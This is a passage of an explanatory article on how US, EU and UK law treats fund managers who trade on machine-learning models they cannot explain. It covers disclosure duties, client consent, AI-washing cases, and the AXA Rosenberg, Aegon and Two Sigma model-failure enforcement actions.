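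The staff suggested that a firm describe its algorithm's assumptions and limitations to clients, but did not suggest that it should be able to explain an individual trade. Their example was an algorithm based on modern portfolio theory, a well-known method of balancing risk against return. Pellworth's trees have no theory behind them, so its description would have to be something like "we assume that patterns in the past fifteen years of data will continue, and we don't know which of them matter most". Clients should hear this assumption, but they would learn much less from it than from a description of a model based on a theory.

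The guidance is also weak authority because the staff offered suggestions rather than rules and wrote mainly about services that put ordinary savers into fairly conventional portfolios.

Selbst and Barocas, writing about automated decisions in general, offer some support for the procedural side. They recommend that regulators look at how and why developers built a model as well as how it works. Developers can record those choices even when nobody can understand the model itself.

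The strict reading would also put index fund managers in breach of duty, since they buy shares in every company in an index and often have no opinion about any of them. Nobody thinks this is a breach, because the manager has good grounds for the rule that selects the shares. Pellworth also has a rule, so the dispute is about whether evidence alone can justify a rule or whether the manager also needs a theory. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades on the strength of trials before anyone knew how the drugs worked. However, a backtest is much weaker evidence than a good clinical trial, because the researcher can adjust the strategy and rerun the test until it gives the desired result.

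The SEC's rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, suggests a middle position. It expressly requires a broker to understand the potential risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends to an ordinary customer. A broker could meet that requirement without knowing why a strategy picks the shares it does, but it would have to know how the customer might lose money.

The procedural reading, with that addition, fits the American texts best, but it still requires more than a good record. Suppose that 30% of Pellworth's portfolio is in small companies. Pellworth can calculate that a 20% fall in small companies would lose the portfolio about 6%, without knowing why the trees selected them. But next month the portfolio might have 80% in small companies, and the same fall would lose it 16%. Pellworth can make a useful statement about future risk only if it caps the holding at 30%. Understanding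 a strategy lets a manager predict roughly what it will buy, so a manager without that understanding has to restrict what it can buy. A manager with neither the understanding nor the limits would struggle to show a reasonable belief about the strategy.

The SEC has not settled whether a manager must understand its own model. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported in October that Daly had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reported in November that examiners were asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI. Those questions concern procedure, so they are at least consistent with the procedural reading.

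### Europe and Britain

European law refers to understanding more often than American law does. The EU's main statute for investment firms, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. A firm that manages a client's portfolio must have a reasonable basis for deciding that each transaction is suitable, and using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. The firm must also have procedures to ensure that it understands the investments it selects.

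The reference to each transaction is less strict than it sounds, because the test is whether the trade fits the client's objectives, ability to bear losses, and knowledge. Pellworth could establish that shares in a large shoemaker suit the pension scheme without knowing why the trees selected them over shares in a bakery.

MiFID II has separate controls for algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Firms must test their algorithms, set trading limits, review their systems every year and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. These rules are mainly meant to stop faulty programs from disrupting the market, so a firm could comply with all of them while its model steadily lost clients' money.

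MiFID II exempts the managers of collective funds, so many hedge fund managers are outside much of it, although its algorithmic trading controls still apply to those that are direct members of an exchange. The EU's fund laws require such managers to have adequate knowledge and understanding of the assets they buy, but do not expressly require them to understand why a model selected those assets.

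The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, applied these duties to AI in a May 2024 statement about services for retail investors. ESMA held management responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and expected managers to have an appropriate understanding of how their firm uses AI. The statement explained existing law and created no new obligations.

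ESMA's suitability guidelines come closer to the strict reading, because under them staff who define the algorithms behind automated advice should understand the algorithms' rationale, risks and rules. That would be a problem for Pellworth if it offered automated advice, since it can state the trees' rules, but its only rationale for them is their record. However, the rationale for an algorithm is a global explanation, and an account of every trade would go well beyond the guidelines. The EU's AI Act adds little for fund managers, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not selecting investments.

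Britain kept its own version of the MiFID II rules after leaving the EU. At the start of 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises asset managers' conduct there, had a policy of applying its existing rules to AI instead of writing AI-specific ones. Under those rules, named senior managers are personally answerable if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as "wait and see" and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA began a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance the same month.

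One advantage of the British approach is that a senior manager who has to defend her own conduct has a strong incentive to find out what the model can do before she approves it, even if no rule sets how much she must understand. Having to defend her conduct may also lead her to demand a reassuring story about the model, which researchers can usually supply.

### Can a client agree to it?

A manager such as Pellworth might hope to avoid the problem by telling the trustees that nobody can explain the model's choices and having them sign.

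The SEC lets a client and an adviser shape their relationship by agreement, as long as the adviser makes full and fair disclosure and the client gives informed consent. The adviser must put the client in a position to understand, but it doesn't have to establish that a particular client did. It can't rely on consent when it knows, or should know, that the client didn't understand. Institutions can generally handle more complicated disclosure than individuals can.

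But even a sophisticated client cannot waive the duty altogether. The SEC also believes that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. If Pellworth never tested the trees, the trustees' signatures would not excuse that failure.

It is unclear how a client can validly agree to a strategy that nobody can describe. The SEC cites a test from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of American common law. Consent excuses what would otherwise be a breach only if it concerns a specific act, or acts of a specified type that one could reasonably expect. A broad release is unlikely to be enforceable, partly because clients can't foresee what they would be permitting. The test addresses disloyal conduct, so it applies to an honest manager's unexplained model only by analogy.

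On that analogy, a clause letting Pellworth's model trade without restriction looks much like a sweeping release. Suppose instead that the clause permits shares in up to fifty American companies, with no more than 4% of the portfolio in any one company, no more than 30% in small companies and no borrowing, and says that nobody can explain the individual choices. The trustees would know what kind of conduct they had agreed to. They couldn't predict the next purchase, but clients of human stock-pickers can't do that either. Clients can therefore consent to a strategy whose individual choices can't be explained, if the manager can describe its limits and has good evidence of how the model behaves within them.

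It works less well when the missing reasons might conceal a conflict of interest. Suppose Pellworth owns a broker and trains its trees to maximise the group's income, including the broker's commissions. The trees might learn to trade more often than is good for the client, and no single trade would reveal it. The SEC says that an adviser who can't disclose a conflict clearly enough should eliminate it or reduce it until disclosure is possible. Pellworth could do that without understanding the trees, by removing commissions from the training target.

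In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required firms to identify and deal with conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, even if the model was a black box. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The general duty of loyalty still applies, but the specific obligation to look inside the model for conflicts never took effect.

Goldstein complicates even a well-drafted consent, because if the trustees buy into Pellworth's hedge fund, the client is the fund. The general partner that signs for a hedge fund is often an affiliate of its manager, so Pellworth could end up explaining the limits of its model to its own affiliate. Some funds appoint an independent representative or a committee of investors to give consent instead. Otherwise, the trustees have to rely mainly on the antifraud rule and on the disclosures they received in the fund's documents before they invested.

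## What must investors be told?

What Pellworth must tell the nurse's trustees depends on how they invest. If they open a separate account, Pellworth must give them a brochure, which is Part 2A of the Form ADV that advisers file with the SEC. If they buy shares in a mutual fund, they get a prospectus. Hedge fund investors usually get a private offering memorandum, and European law also lists information they must receive before they invest. Managers don't have to give reasons for individual trades in any of these documents.

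### The brochure

Under Item 8 of the SEC's *Form ADV Part 2*, a manager must describe its methods of analysis and investment strategies, and explain the material risks of each significant method or strategy. If a method involves "significant or unusual risks", the manager must discuss them in detail. Under Item 4, a firm that presents itself as a specialist in quantitative analysis must also explain what that service involves.

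Pellworth could say in one sentence that it ranks 500 companies with a statistical model trained on fifteen years of accounts and share prices. It is harder to decide whether it must also discuss, as a risk, its inability to explain the rankings. The form does not mention models that nobody can explain. But a manager that cannot explain its strategy may find out that the strategy has stopped working only by losing money, and that risk seems unusual enough to deserve a paragraph in the disclosure.

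The form's instructions also remind advisers that they must disclose all material facts, including those no item covers. Managers evidently expect investors to care when a strategy can't be explained. Man Group held back its system partly for fear of how big clients would react. Pellworth might argue that the lack of reasons is immaterial, since Chen and colleagues found that unexplained signals held up about as well as published ones, but a manager who expects to lose clients over a fact will have trouble arguing that it is unimportant.

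An adviser must give each client the brochure before or when they sign a contract, and must update it every year. A hedge fund manager's client is generally the fund, so the fund's investors have no clear right to a copy. However, anyone can read the brochures on the SEC's website.

The SEC does not check brochures before managers publish them, and managers must say so on the cover page. In August 2026 the SEC brought 38 actions against entities that had allegedly exploited this lack of checks by filing false Forms ADV to pass as legitimate American advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026).

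### Prospectuses and private funds

A mutual fund manager has to tell investors slightly more. Form N-1A, the SEC's template for prospectuses, requires the manager to describe the fund's main strategies and risks, and to explain in general terms how it decides which securities to buy and sell. This is the closest American law comes to requiring reasons, and it effectively requires a global explanation. A manager who buys cheap shares can easily give one. Pellworth would have to say that it buys the fifty shares its trees rank highest, which is accurate but tells an ordinary saver very little.

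A hedge fund manager who sells only to institutions and wealthy people doesn't have to give them any particular document, but what the manager tells them must be honest. After losing the Goldstein case, the SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-8 in *Prohibition of Fraud by Advisers to Certain Pooled Investment Vehicles* (2007). The rule's text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Pooled investment vehicles* (2026), forbids telling a fund's investors or prospective investors anything untrue about a material fact, or leaving out a material fact if that makes the manager's other statements misleading. vLex's *SEC Affirms Its Enforcement Authority With New Anti-Fraud Rule* explains that the rule added no duty to file or report anything.

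The rule therefore prohibits half-truths without requiring a manager to describe its method, its risks or its reasons. If Pellworth's memorandum mentions only "a proprietary quantitative process", investors learn almost nothing, but they may not have been misled. If it says that Pellworth "finds companies whose growth other investors have overlooked", readers will assume that somebody knows why the shares should rise, so Pellworth would have to add that nobody does.

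This gives managers an incentive to write as little as possible about how their models work. The law firm Sheppard Mullin in effect criticised the rule for adding to this incentive, because the SEC has to prove only that a disclosure was false or misleading. On that reading, a careless sentence can count as fraud even if no investor loses money.

Investors in European hedge funds are entitled to more. Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/61/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) applies to managers of alternative funds, which include hedge funds. Before anyone invests, the manager must describe the fund's strategy and objectives, the assets it may buy, "the techniques it may employ and all associated risks", any restrictions, and the use of borrowing. The directive's 2024 revision kept this wording, as the amended text published by the law firm Carey Olsen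 shows.

"All associated risks" is broader than the American phrase "material risks". But the list still covers methods and risks, not reasons. It's also unclear whether a machine-learning model counts as a "technique", since that word more naturally describes borrowing or short selling.

The manager must also tell investors about material changes, but it is hard to say what counts as one when a model keeps learning. If Pellworth retrains its trees every month, it may own a very different portfolio by the summer. Pellworth would probably reply that its strategy is the training procedure, which hasn't changed. That answer is reasonable only if the memorandum described the training procedure, and not just what the fund was buying at the time.

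### What model-driven managers admit

Renaissance Technologies told investors in its March 2020 brochure that a fund's profits depend on the accuracy of its forecast and cost models, and that "no assurance can be given of the models' accuracy". It warned of large losses if the patterns behind its models changed in ways it did not anticipate. It also disclosed that staff occasionally override the system, in rare cases because they think risk is substantially higher than the models estimate.

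The firm was much less open about its holdings, which it generally does not disclose to investors. In certain funds, however, investors who put in at least $50 million or $100 million could join a series with "enhanced portfolio transparency". But a list of holdings would not show them why the model had chosen those shares.

AQR described its research more fully in its March 2025 brochure. It said it first identifies an investment approach, then builds a model to test it and works out "testable implications". It listed among its risks "errors related to the operation of quantitative models", which could cause substantial losses.

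That account fits a researcher who begins with a hypothesis better than it fits Cliff Asness's admission three months later that AQR was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain. AQR's description of its methods also leaves out machine learning, which the firm's flagship fund already relied on. The description isn't necessarily misleading, since it covers the whole firm and refers broadly to algorithms and a "proprietary signal construction methodology". But a client would have learned more about the firm's growing use of unexplained patterns from the Financial Times than from that description.

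Voleon, an investment manager in Berkeley, California, that uses machine learning, lets investors choose among its funds but tells them that they have "no opportunity to select particular investments or strategies". According to a summary of its November 2025 filing in WhaleWisdom's *Voleon Capital Management LP*, investors may be unable to find out the full details of the firm's approach, or whether it has changed, and Voleon may put money into undisclosed strategies or markets without advance notice.

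An investor could read all these passages and still not know whether the staff understand their own models. Renaissance warned that its models might be wrong, and Voleon warns that investors might not see what its models do. A manager that perfectly understood its own secret strategy could publish either warning.

Managers are writing more about AI in their disclosures. Seward & Kissel's *Latest Disclosure Trends in the Form ADV Brochure* (2025) compared current and previous brochures from a random sample of the 200 largest advisers in its field, which includes hedge funds and private equity. Many had added text about AI and machine learning, and a number had added risk warnings, some of them about AI used by outside suppliers. The law firm attributed the changes to rapid developments in technology, markets and regulation, and did not suggest that clients had asked for them.

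### Claiming AI that isn't there

The SEC's AI disclosure cases against advisers have mostly concerned the opposite problem, which lawyers call AI washing, where a firm boasts about a model it doesn't have.

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first two cases against investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed that it fed its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, into AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". It had never built an algorithm that used the data in this way. Delphia conceded this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making false claims until 2023, including some in its SEC filings. It paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not substantiate, and made false claims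 about "expert AI-driven forecasts". It paid a $175,000 penalty. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC brought a similar case in October 2024 against Rimar Capital, whose owner, Itai Liptz, had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors. Rimar claimed to have an AI-driven platform that traded automatically for clients, but the SEC found this was false. Liptz agreed to a $250,000 penalty and gave back about $214,000, and a board member paid $60,000.

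More recent cases look like ordinary theft with AI in the sales pitch. Romero (2026) reported in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the SEC sued in October over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. The SEC alleges that the platform's trading signals never existed, and that two shell entities impersonated advisers at real firms, recruited more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million.

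None of these cases was about a real model that its owner could not explain. They show that a manager must tell the truth about whether it uses AI, which is a fairly modest requirement. The same rules should also apply to a manager that overstates how well its staff understand its trades. If Pellworth told clients that its analysts understood the reason for every purchase, that would be as false as Delphia's claim about its algorithm, and arguably more harmful, because Pellworth's clients would rely on a safeguard that did not exist.

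The SEC has kept looking for misleading claims. In *By creating a new AI and exams position*, Nicodemus (2026) suggested in July that a new post at the agency might lead to tougher enforcement of its Marketing Rule, which covers advisers' advertising. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, has said his staff are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

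### The rule the SEC abandoned

The SEC's proposed predictive data analytics rule of 2023 would have required firms to do more than disclose conflicts of interest. It would have covered any algorithm, model or similar method that a firm used to predict or direct investors' behaviour or investment outcomes. A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and, if it put them ahead of the investor's, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

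For Pellworth, that would have meant examining the trees' 300 inputs. One of them might be the fee that brokers pay Pellworth for lending out clients' shares. If the trees had learned to favour shares that earn high lending fees, Pellworth would have had to remove the input or correct for it. Showing that none of the other 299 inputs was a proxy for the fee would have been harder, since shares that are expensive to borrow tend to have other things in common.

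The SEC expected firms to have trouble identifying conflicts of interest in black-box models. It suggested that firms could build explanatory features into a model if they could not otherwise identify its conflicts, and accepted that some firms might have to stop using a model.

Supporters thought disclosure was a poor remedy for conflicts inside complicated software. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that a model could optimise for the firm's revenue as well as the client's interests and repeat the result across millions of accounts. A client can't give meaningful consent to a conflict if even the firm doesn't know how strongly it affects the advice.

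Opponents objected first that the proposed rule's definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet that forecasts returns, so a firm might have had to document conflicts in tools it had used harmlessly for decades. Hester Peirce, one of two commissioners who voted against the proposal, also objected that the SEC was abandoning its usual reliance on disclosure and informed choice. Advisers pointed out that they already had a duty of loyalty.

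The critics were right about the spreadsheets. A narrower rule, covering only models trained on data that included the firm's own revenue, would have kept most of the benefit at much lower cost. But even the broad version would not have given investors reasons for trades, because it was meant to make firms look for conflicts of interest.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with thirteen others. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance asking public companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on the business. Advocates wanted disclosures that investors could compare across companies. Sceptics, including the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on the existing duty to disclose whatever is material.

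The recommendation was aimed at companies that issue shares, not at funds that use models to pick shares, and asset managers still work under the general rules. The Commission had not adopted the recommendation as a rule by the end of October 2026, when EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reported that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors.

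### Do investors read it, and does it change anything?

Few people seem to read long financial disclosures. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counted requests for company annual reports in the logs of the SEC's online database, excluding automated downloads. The average report received 28.4 requests over the day it was filed and the day after. This count understates readership because some investors get the same information elsewhere, but it is very small for a document that a company may spend months preparing.

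Making documents shorter doesn't necessarily help. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009), Beshears, Choi and colleagues had 186 Harvard staff members choose portfolios of mutual funds, giving some the full prospectuses and others the SEC's short summary version. The researchers found no evidence that the shorter document changed what people chose. Many participants also bought funds with large, avoidable upfront charges, even when investing for only one month.

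The wording of a warning may matter more than its length. In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) showed people an advertisement for a fund with high past returns and varied the disclaimer. The standard disclaimer, that past performance does not guarantee future results, did not change people's willingness to invest or the returns they expected. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't persist reduced both.

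"No assurance can be given of the models' accuracy" resembles the standard disclaimer. Readers learn from it that something is uncertain, which they already knew, whereas they probably learned something new from the stronger disclaimer. If the result carries over to model-driven funds, a warning should include a fact, such as how long similar models have lasted or how much this model lost in its worst year.

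These studies mostly concern ordinary savers, but *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2008) found that even hedge fund investors chased past returns just as strongly when a fund had more operational risk. The study used the Forms ADV that hedge fund managers had to file in 2006, before the Goldstein decision undid the requirement. Managers with past legal or regulatory problems ran funds with less borrowing and more concentrated ownership, which suggests that lenders and business partners already knew about the risk. The researchers concluded that investors either lacked the information or thought it immaterial.

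In *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), Dimmock and Gerken used Form ADV filings to estimate which advisers were most likely to commit fraud. Avoiding the riskiest 5% of firms would have spared an investor 29% of the fraud cases and more than 40% of the money lost. The useful disclosures were specific facts, such as past violations and conflicts of interest, that a firm could not easily turn into a general warning.

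Disclosure can work when it gives a diligent reader facts that differ from one manager to the next. Disclosure forms have no field for comparable facts about models, so nobody can sort managers by the share of trades they are unable to explain.

### Whom does a general warning protect?

Critics argue that risk warnings are written to protect the manager from lawsuits. If the trustees sue after a bad year, Pellworth can point to page 14 of its brochure, where it told them that its models might fail. The warning helps the trustees much less, because nearly every quantitative manager prints the same sentence.

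Investors learn little about whether a manager can explain its strategy from a warning that its models may be inaccurate. To use invented numbers, suppose a trustee believes that 20% of model-driven managers run unexplained strategies, and that 90% of those managers give this warning, as do 80% of the others. Reading the warning should raise her estimate that a manager's strategy is unexplained from 20% to only 22%. Now suppose that 60% of managers with unexplained strategies state plainly that they can't give reasons for their trades, and that 1% of the others say so by mistake. Reading that statement should raise her estimate from 20% to 94%.

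A warning can even make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $20.16, and $24.16 when they had to disclose how they were paid. The students did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference. Guessing the value of coins is very different from investing in a hedge fund, and the experiment tested conflicts of interest rather than uncertain models. But a manager who has warned clients about its model might also feel less obliged to keep testing it.

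Vague disclosures give a manager only limited legal protection. The SEC instructs advisers who have a conflict with only some clients to say so, rather than writing that they "may" have one. The same principle ought to apply to models, because warning that a model might have flaws is misleading if the manager already knows of one. Two Sigma, a large quantitative manager, settled a case over known vulnerabilities in its models and repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, according to Opalesque's *SEC settles charges against US hedge fund Two Sigma* (2025).

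Managers can fairly reply to critics who want more detail that rivals also read brochures and would copy a good signal. But this argument defends a secret strategy much better than an unexplained one. Pellworth could disclose that nobody knows why its decision trees select particular shares, and competitors could not profit from that information.

The more serious objection is that a frank warning could push clients towards managers who tell better stories. Trustees who rejected Pellworth for its candour might choose a fund that sounds better but is no safer. This harm would be greatest if only a few managers were candid.

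A better disclosure would pair the admission with facts that clients can use. Pellworth could write that it cannot give reasons for individual purchases, that it never holds more than 30% in small companies, that it retrains the model every month, and that the strategy lost 31% in the worst year of its backtest. The trustees could then check the 30% limit against their next account statement, and if Pellworth had exceeded it, the SEC would have a specific false statement to pursue.

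## What have regulators punished when a model went wrong?

The SEC has also acted against managers whose models were real but faulty. Its main cases concern AXA Rosenberg (2011), the American fund business of the insurer Aegon (2018) and Two Sigma (2025). All the firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the facts come mostly from the SEC and no court has tested them.

### AXA Rosenberg and the missing risk

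AXA Rosenberg chose shares with an alpha model, a risk model and an optimiser. Its co-founder Barr Rosenberg, a former Berkeley finance professor, had pioneered the measurement of common factor risk. By 2007 the firm managed $135 billion for pension funds and other investors, according to *Risk Management Breakdown at AXA Rosenberg* (Larcker and Tayan, 2013).

In April 2007 the firm's research centre put a new risk model into use. Two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser, and nobody independent reviewed their work. Some parts of the risk model produced percentages and others produced decimals. The SEC found that the code failed to convert the decimals to percentages, so the optimiser gave common factor risk far too little weight.

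An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose Pellworth's portfolio has common factor risk of 6% and stock-specific risk of 3%. If the two are independent, the variance is the sum of their squares, 36 + 9 = 45, and the volatility is 6.7%. If the 6 reaches the optimiser as 0.06, its square is 0.0036, so the optimiser calculates a variance of about 9 and a volatility of about 3%.

The optimiser will then choose different shares. Suppose this portfolio is full of clothing and shoe companies and has a predicted return of 6.5%. A more varied portfolio has a predicted return of 6.0% and the same stock-specific risk, but its common factor risk is only 3%, so its variance is 18. If Pellworth sets λ at 0.05 and trading costs nothing, the varied portfolio scores 6.0 − 0.05 × 18, or 5.10, and the clothing portfolio scores 4.25. With the error, both variances shrink to about 9. The varied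 portfolio then scores 5.55 and the clothing portfolio scores 6.05, so Pellworth buys the clothing portfolio.

Squaring may also explain why published accounts disagree about the size of AXA Rosenberg's error. Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, infers that some factors had a hundredth of their intended weight. Larcker and Tayan report that some risk figures were too small by a factor of ten thousand. In the Pellworth example, the common factor risk is too small by a factor of a hundred, so its contribution to the variance is too small by a factor of ten thousand, because variance is risk squared.

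The firm ran simulations before it released the new model, but they didn't reveal the error. Larcker and Tayan give a plausible reason. The simulations showed more risk, but everyone expected that because clients had asked for higher returns and the board had agreed to take more market risk.

Nobody noticed the error until June 2009, when an employee who was comparing the model with its planned replacement saw odd results and traced them to the code. He wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg, who was the firm's chairman and owned or controlled 21% of it, decided to wait for the next version of the risk model and told the staff who knew to keep quiet, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). The employee asked whether they should tell the global chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no. (Larcker and Tayan write that the investment chief did hear about it,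 so the accounts conflict.)

Clients had been complaining that they held too much in certain industries, as one would expect when an optimiser ignores common factor risk, and a team in London had started testing the model in response. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the researchers admitted to the team that it existed. Later that month an investment committee approved the correction for American portfolios, though some members didn't know that the change fixed an error. In October a director asked Rosenberg about the model's poor performance, and he answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

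Meanwhile, the firm gave its clients other explanations. In July it blamed market volatility for one client's results, and in August it told a mutual fund client that the controls on common factor risk were working. The chief executive learned of the error only in November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later. In its letter to them, the firm admitted that common factor risks had been "significantly underrepresented", as IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error* reported.

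Consultants estimated that the error had cost 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 client portfolios about $217 million, or roughly $357,000 each. The firm's rules required staff to tell senior management about any control failure that lost $25,000.

The firm repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry (SEC, 2011). The SEC (2012) took no action against a senior executive who had urged colleagues to tell the chief executive about the error and later helped investigators. Many clients left, and by the end of the investigations the firm managed only $20 billion.

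Pittman, a lawyer who has represented AXA Rosenberg, thinks the SEC overreached. He argues that programming errors are unavoidable, and that deciding when to fix one is an investment decision like any other. The loss averaged about 0.22% of assets, during a financial crisis when most quantitative managers did badly. He also objects that the firm had to compensate clients for the whole period from 2007, including two years when nobody knew about the error. To him that looks like strict liability, or liability without fault.

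Some of this is persuasive. An expert could reasonably decide to fix a small error in September instead of June, and the SEC did not explain what Rosenberg stood to gain by waiting. But the 0.22% figure is the loss as a share of all the firm's assets, including the 813 portfolios that lost nothing from the error. Rosenberg also made his decision without a proper estimate of what the error was costing clients. And no view about timing could justify telling a client in August that a control was working when it wasn't.

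The strict liability objection is harder to answer. The SEC did identify a fault in 2007, when the research centre released the code without independent quality control. But the settlement left open whether a careful firm would have caught the error.

### Aegon's emotionless models

AXA Rosenberg's model came from one of the most admired researchers in the field, but AEGON USA Investment Management, in Iowa, relied on models built by an analyst who had a new MBA and no portfolio management experience or formal training in financial modelling. Between 2011 and 2015 Aegon used them for 15 funds and strategies, which three sister companies under the Transamerica name sold or oversaw. Investors put billions of dollars into these products, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018).

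The marketing described the investment process as "emotionless" and "model-driven", and one of the companies claimed that a quantitative strategy "limits the potential for human error". The analyst said in a podcast that he couldn't override the model. The SEC reasoned in *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) that such claims "necessarily implied that the models worked as intended".

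In autumn 2011, Aegon's internal auditors warned that the firm had no formal controls on building models and did not have anyone independent validate the results. Managers estimated that they could fix this by March 2012. A risk employee also objected that launching the Transamerica Tactical Income Fund before anyone had validated its model was putting "the cart before the horse". Aegon launched the fund anyway. A quick review by colleagues found within three days that the model's allocations did not add up to 100%.

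Aegon corrected that mistake but did not begin a full validation until the summer of 2013. Its staff then found "numerous errors in logic, methodology, and basic math" in the income fund's model. In all, the models contained more than 50 errors. In some places the analyst had entered a number such as 1.77 instead of 1.77%, which made it a hundred times too large.

In September 2013 Aegon stopped using the income fund's model, and it had no validated replacement until the following May. It didn't tell investors, the fund's board or the Transamerica companies. Two of those companies found out by March 2014, and they didn't tell investors either. The funds' prospectuses first stated that the managers "may" use a "proprietary quantitative model" after Aegon had stopped using at least one of the models. Earlier prospectuses hadn't disclosed the models' risks while Aegon relied on them.

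In May, Aegon had one of the Transamerica companies change its marketing to say "using a combination of qualitative and quantitative factors" instead of "using a quantitative econometric model". Aegon gave no reason, and the company didn't ask for one.

The income fund's documents also misinformed investors about who managed it. Until March 2012 they named a senior manager as the only portfolio manager. He learned this after the board had approved the fund, a decision based partly on his involvement. He asked Aegon to remove his name, but it refused. When a colleague asked him to approve a description of the investment process for some related portfolios, he forwarded the request with the message "Help".

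The income fund also paid monthly dividends that Aegon and Transamerica had said would come from its holdings' earnings, but eight of the first 22 included some of the investors' own capital. In other portfolios, volatility controls could push the share in stocks well below the advertised level. Aegon predicted that one portfolio with a 75% target would average about 59% in stocks.

The four companies paid $97.6 million, all of it for investors. Part of the case concerned false performance records from an outside firm, F-Squared, whose strategies one Transamerica company had also sold. Two former Aegon executives, Bradley Beman and Kevin Giles, paid $65,000 and $25,000. SEC Actions' *Untested, Error Ridden Models Yield $97 Million SEC Settlement* explains that the orders against them rested on the rules about written compliance procedures and similar safeguards in section 206(4).

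AXA Rosenberg had repaid estimated investment losses, but the SEC had the Aegon companies distribute money in proportion to the fees and commissions each investor had paid. This makes sense, because the investors had paid for a tested process that did not exist. Losses would also have been difficult to estimate, because Aegon had no correct models to show what the 15 funds and strategies would have earned.

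### Two Sigma and the copied forecasts

Two Sigma reviewed its models before releasing them, but many employees could afterwards edit the database that stored the models' parameters, the adjustable numbers that control how a model behaves. Staff had warned about this by March 2019, but according to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, Two Sigma did not deal with the problem until August 2023.

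By then, one modeller had altered 14 released models without permission. The changes affected how closely those models resembled others at the firm.

A fund with many models wants each one to add something new. If N models have the same Sharpe ratio S, the same volatility and the same correlation ρ (rho) with one another, an equal mix of them has a Sharpe ratio of

S × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

Suppose Pellworth has four models, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The mix has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 if their returns are uncorrelated, but only 0.52 if the correlation is 0.9, so in the second case the three extra models add almost nothing.

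Pellworth could therefore include a parameter that removes whatever a new model has in common with the old ones. Suppose its existing model forecasts that the shoemaker will beat the average company by 0.40%. A new model forecasts 0.35%, of which 0.30% repeats the existing forecast and 0.05% is new. With the parameter at its full setting, the new model adds only 0.05%, and the combined forecast is 0.45%. If the modeller secretly turns the parameter down to zero, the combined forecast becomes 0.75%, and Pellworth buys far too much of the shoemaker because it has counted the shared 0.30% twice. The new model also appears much more useful than it is, which benefits the modeller if their bonus depends on how useful it appears.

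In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, told the firm his models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy other models. As a result, according to the SEC, Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

Some clients gained more than $400 million from the changes, and others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and paid $90 million in penalties. An adviser owes its duty to each client, so it cannot offset one client's loss with another's gain. The gains also don't excuse the error, because the clients who gained had taken risks that neither they nor Two Sigma had chosen.

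The scheme began to come to light in 2023, when colleagues noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with others than expected, Reuters reporter Stempel wrote. Federal prosecutors allege that Wu then made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that he had tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

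Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. A grand jury indictment made public in September 2025 charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him the same day. Prosecutors said his inflated pay for one year was about $23 million and described him as a fugitive. Stempel reported that Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

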